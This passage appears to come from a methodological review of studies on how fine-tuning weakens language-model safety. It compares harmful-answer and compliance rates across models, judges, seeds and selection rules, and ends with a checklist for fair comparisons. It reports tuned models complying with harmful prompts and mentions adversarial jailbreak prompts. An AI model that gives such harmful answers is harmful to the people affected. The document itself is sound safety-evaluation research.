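Task accuracy rose in all 16 cases, by 3 to 54 points. Harmful answers rose in 11 cases, eight of them by under 3 points, and fell in the other five. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B went from 45.9% to 68.5% accuracy and gave harmful answers to about 33 more of the 1,840 prompts. Qwen3 4B went from 57.7% to 72.8% accuracy, while its harmful answers fell by more than two-thirds. Qwen started with far more harmful answers, so it had more room to improve. Two studies that each used only one of these models would have reached opposite conclusions about GSM8K.

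The result also depends on when training stops. Harmful answers generally increased in the first two passes and then declined, while accuracy usually kept rising until the last pass. Only Llama 3.2 1B ended with more harmful answers on average. The researchers don't know why safety recovered. A study that stops after one pass, as *DataRx* does, may therefore measure a model when it is near its least safe.

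One pass over the data also gives different datasets different amounts of training. With 16 examples per batch, it takes about 140 updates on ARC and 800 on Alpaca. The researchers sometimes reduced the batch size to 8 or 4 to fit in memory, which would have increased the number of updates.

They also tested SafeLoRA, which pulls the LoRA changes back towards the weight differences that separate an aligned model from its base model. On GSM8K, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than ordinary LoRA (3.2% against 6.9%) and lost less than a point of accuracy. On the science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen3 8B gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA (9.7% against 5.7%) and was slightly less accurate.

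The choice of saved model affected the rate of harmful answers even when the method and data were the same. With SafeLoRA and Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the safest saved model gave 3.3% harmful answers and the most accurate gave 6.7%, though their accuracy differed by only 2 points.

### When judges and benchmarks disagree

The highest figure in the table, 48.7% for Qwen3 4B on ARC, is mostly a measurement error. ARC's training answers are single letters, and the tuned model often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter too. Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe. It also labeled Llama 3.1 8B tuned on BoolQ as harmful for answering "FALSE" when asked for help destroying evidence of a murder. In both cases, Llama Guard misclassified replies from a model that had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

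A short calculation shows how much damage such errors can do to a comparison. If a share *r* of the answers is really harmful, and the judge flags a share *s* of the harmful answers and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose two selection rules each produce a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and the judge catches 95% of those answers. If one model writes normal sentences and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless answers, its measured rate is 5.7%. If the other model replies in single letters and the judge wrongly flags 20% of its harmless answers, its measured rate is 23.8%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the format of the answers. Selection rules often change the format, for instance by favouring long answers or exam questions, so this error may not cancel out when the rules are compared.

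Judges can also disagree because they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge, supplied with the SORRY-Bench prompts, to decide whether each answer complied with the request. Among models tuned on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a dubious request without saying anything dangerous. For Llama 3.2 1B, harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose overall.

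Compliance judges also produce odd labels. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner. The tuned model replied with a vague remark about the economy, and the SORRY-Bench judge labeled the reply as compliance.

The choice of prompts can reverse a safety comparison even when the judge stays the same. After five training passes over GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on 500 clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. An average over several prompt sets hides such differences and depends on the sizes of the sets. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of one set and 4% of another, and model B to 6% and 8%. If the first set has 440 prompts and the second has 500, A looks safer overall (6.8%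 against B's 7.1%), but swapping the sizes makes B look safer (6.9% against A's 7.2%).

### Random seeds and temperature

Fraser and colleagues, from the same research council, measured how much results vary when nothing important changes. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and an equal number of Alpaca examples for five passes. They repeated every run with five random seeds. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, so it isn't clear how reliably the models refused before this tuning.

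In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes on Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the harmful prompts, depending on the seed. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. If each rule gets *n* training runs, the standard error of the difference between two rules is then

$$4 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

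This comes to 5.7 points with one run per rule and 2.5 points with five. Choosing the best-scoring of several rules makes the problem worse. If six rules were equally good and each had one run, the highest score would beat the average by about 5 points through chance alone. Most cases are less noisy than this one, but Cao and colleagues found even larger differences between some seeds.

Some of the variation comes from temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the tuned Llama models' average compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral. The ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with one Llama run could have found the opposite. Repeating the test on the same model at 0.7 also gave different scores, which usually varied more after tuning than before.

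Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rose or stayed level with more passes over the training data, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually saw harmful answers decline after an early peak. The choice of judge may explain part of this difference, because the first trend is in compliance and the second in harmfulness. The studies also used different learning rates, different batch sizes and mostly different models.

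One experiment does show that the content of the data matters. Fraser and colleagues kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions, replaced the answers with Llama's own, and trained with the same settings. The model's compliance with harmful prompts rose far less than it did after training on the original answers. Training itself therefore causes only a small part of the increase, and the rest depends on the answers the model is trained on.

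### What a fair comparison needs

These results suggest a list of conditions for any test of selection rules:

1. Every rule gets the same number of examples, passes and updates. The researchers should also report the number of tokens. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to tune GPT-4o mini on their Alpaca sample and $37.95 for the same number of Dolly pairs, because Dolly's pairs contain more tokens.
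2. The researchers tune the learning rate for each subset, using task data that they don't use for the final test. If that is too expensive, they should at least repeat the comparison at a second rate.
3. A random subset of the same size serves as the control. It has to come from the same filtered pool, or the filter will get credit that belongs to the rule, or the reverse.
4. Each rule gets about five runs with different seeds, and the random control gets a new sample for each run.
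5. The comparison uses models that have reached the same task accuracy, such as 65% on GSM8K. Otherwise a rule can look safe because the model learned nothing from its examples.
6. One judge measures compliance and another measures harm, and the researchers report each set of prompts separately. They should also read some of the answers on which the judges disagree.
7. The models also answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to detect over-refusal.
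8. The researchers check that the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, for which they used the older model GPT-2. A fluent but irrelevant answer could still pass, so it's worth reading a few dozen answers as well.

Meeting these conditions needn't be very expensive for small models. Testing six selection rules with five seeds at each of two learning rates takes 60 training runs. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that tuning LLaMA-7B on all of Alpaca costs $16, so 60 such runs would cost $960. Training on subsets would cost less, but judging the answers would add to the total.

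### Checking two studies against the list

*DataRx* meets several of these conditions. Every rule supplies one safety example per 100 task examples, training always lasts one pass over the data, and the paper reports task accuracy, a random control and results on three sets of harmful prompts. But the main tests use only the higher learning rate, although the researchers had already found that the learning rate affects how much tuning reduces refusals. They report no repeated runs, measure over-refusal only after tuning on GSM8K, and use only Llama Guard 3 to judge whether answers are harmful. Three of the seven tasks have closed answers, so tuning on them could produce the kind of replies that Llama Guard 3 misreads, and the paper reports no coherence check.

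The lack of repeated runs matters most for the small differences. With Aegis as the safety dataset, DataRx beat stratified refusals on Llama 3 by an average of 1.7 points. About two-thirds of that lead comes from one task, code, where the rates were 15.0% and 23.1%. For Qwen2.5 on the same task, random Aegis examples gave a rate of 3.2%, while the other six ways of choosing or rewriting them gave 12.9% to 26.6%. The 3.2% could be a lucky run or a printing error, and repeated runs would be needed to find out. DataRx's much larger leads with BeaverTails are harder to attribute to chance.

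*Follow the Gradient* does better on random variation. It compares SafeTulu with random removal of the same share of data, trains each model with three seeds, and tests both capability and over-refusal. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so three runs give about 300 answers per model. This allows a rough estimate of the standard error, treating the answers as independent:

| Model | SafeTulu's lead over random removal | Approximate standard error |
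|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.0 points | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.7 points | 3.9 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 6.7 points | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 points | 2.3 |

The leads for Qwen and the small Llama model are probably real, while either of the other two could be due to chance. All four are in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall result. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the three runs share the same requests and the adversarial prompts come from a separate search against each model. A poor search can make a model look safer than it is.
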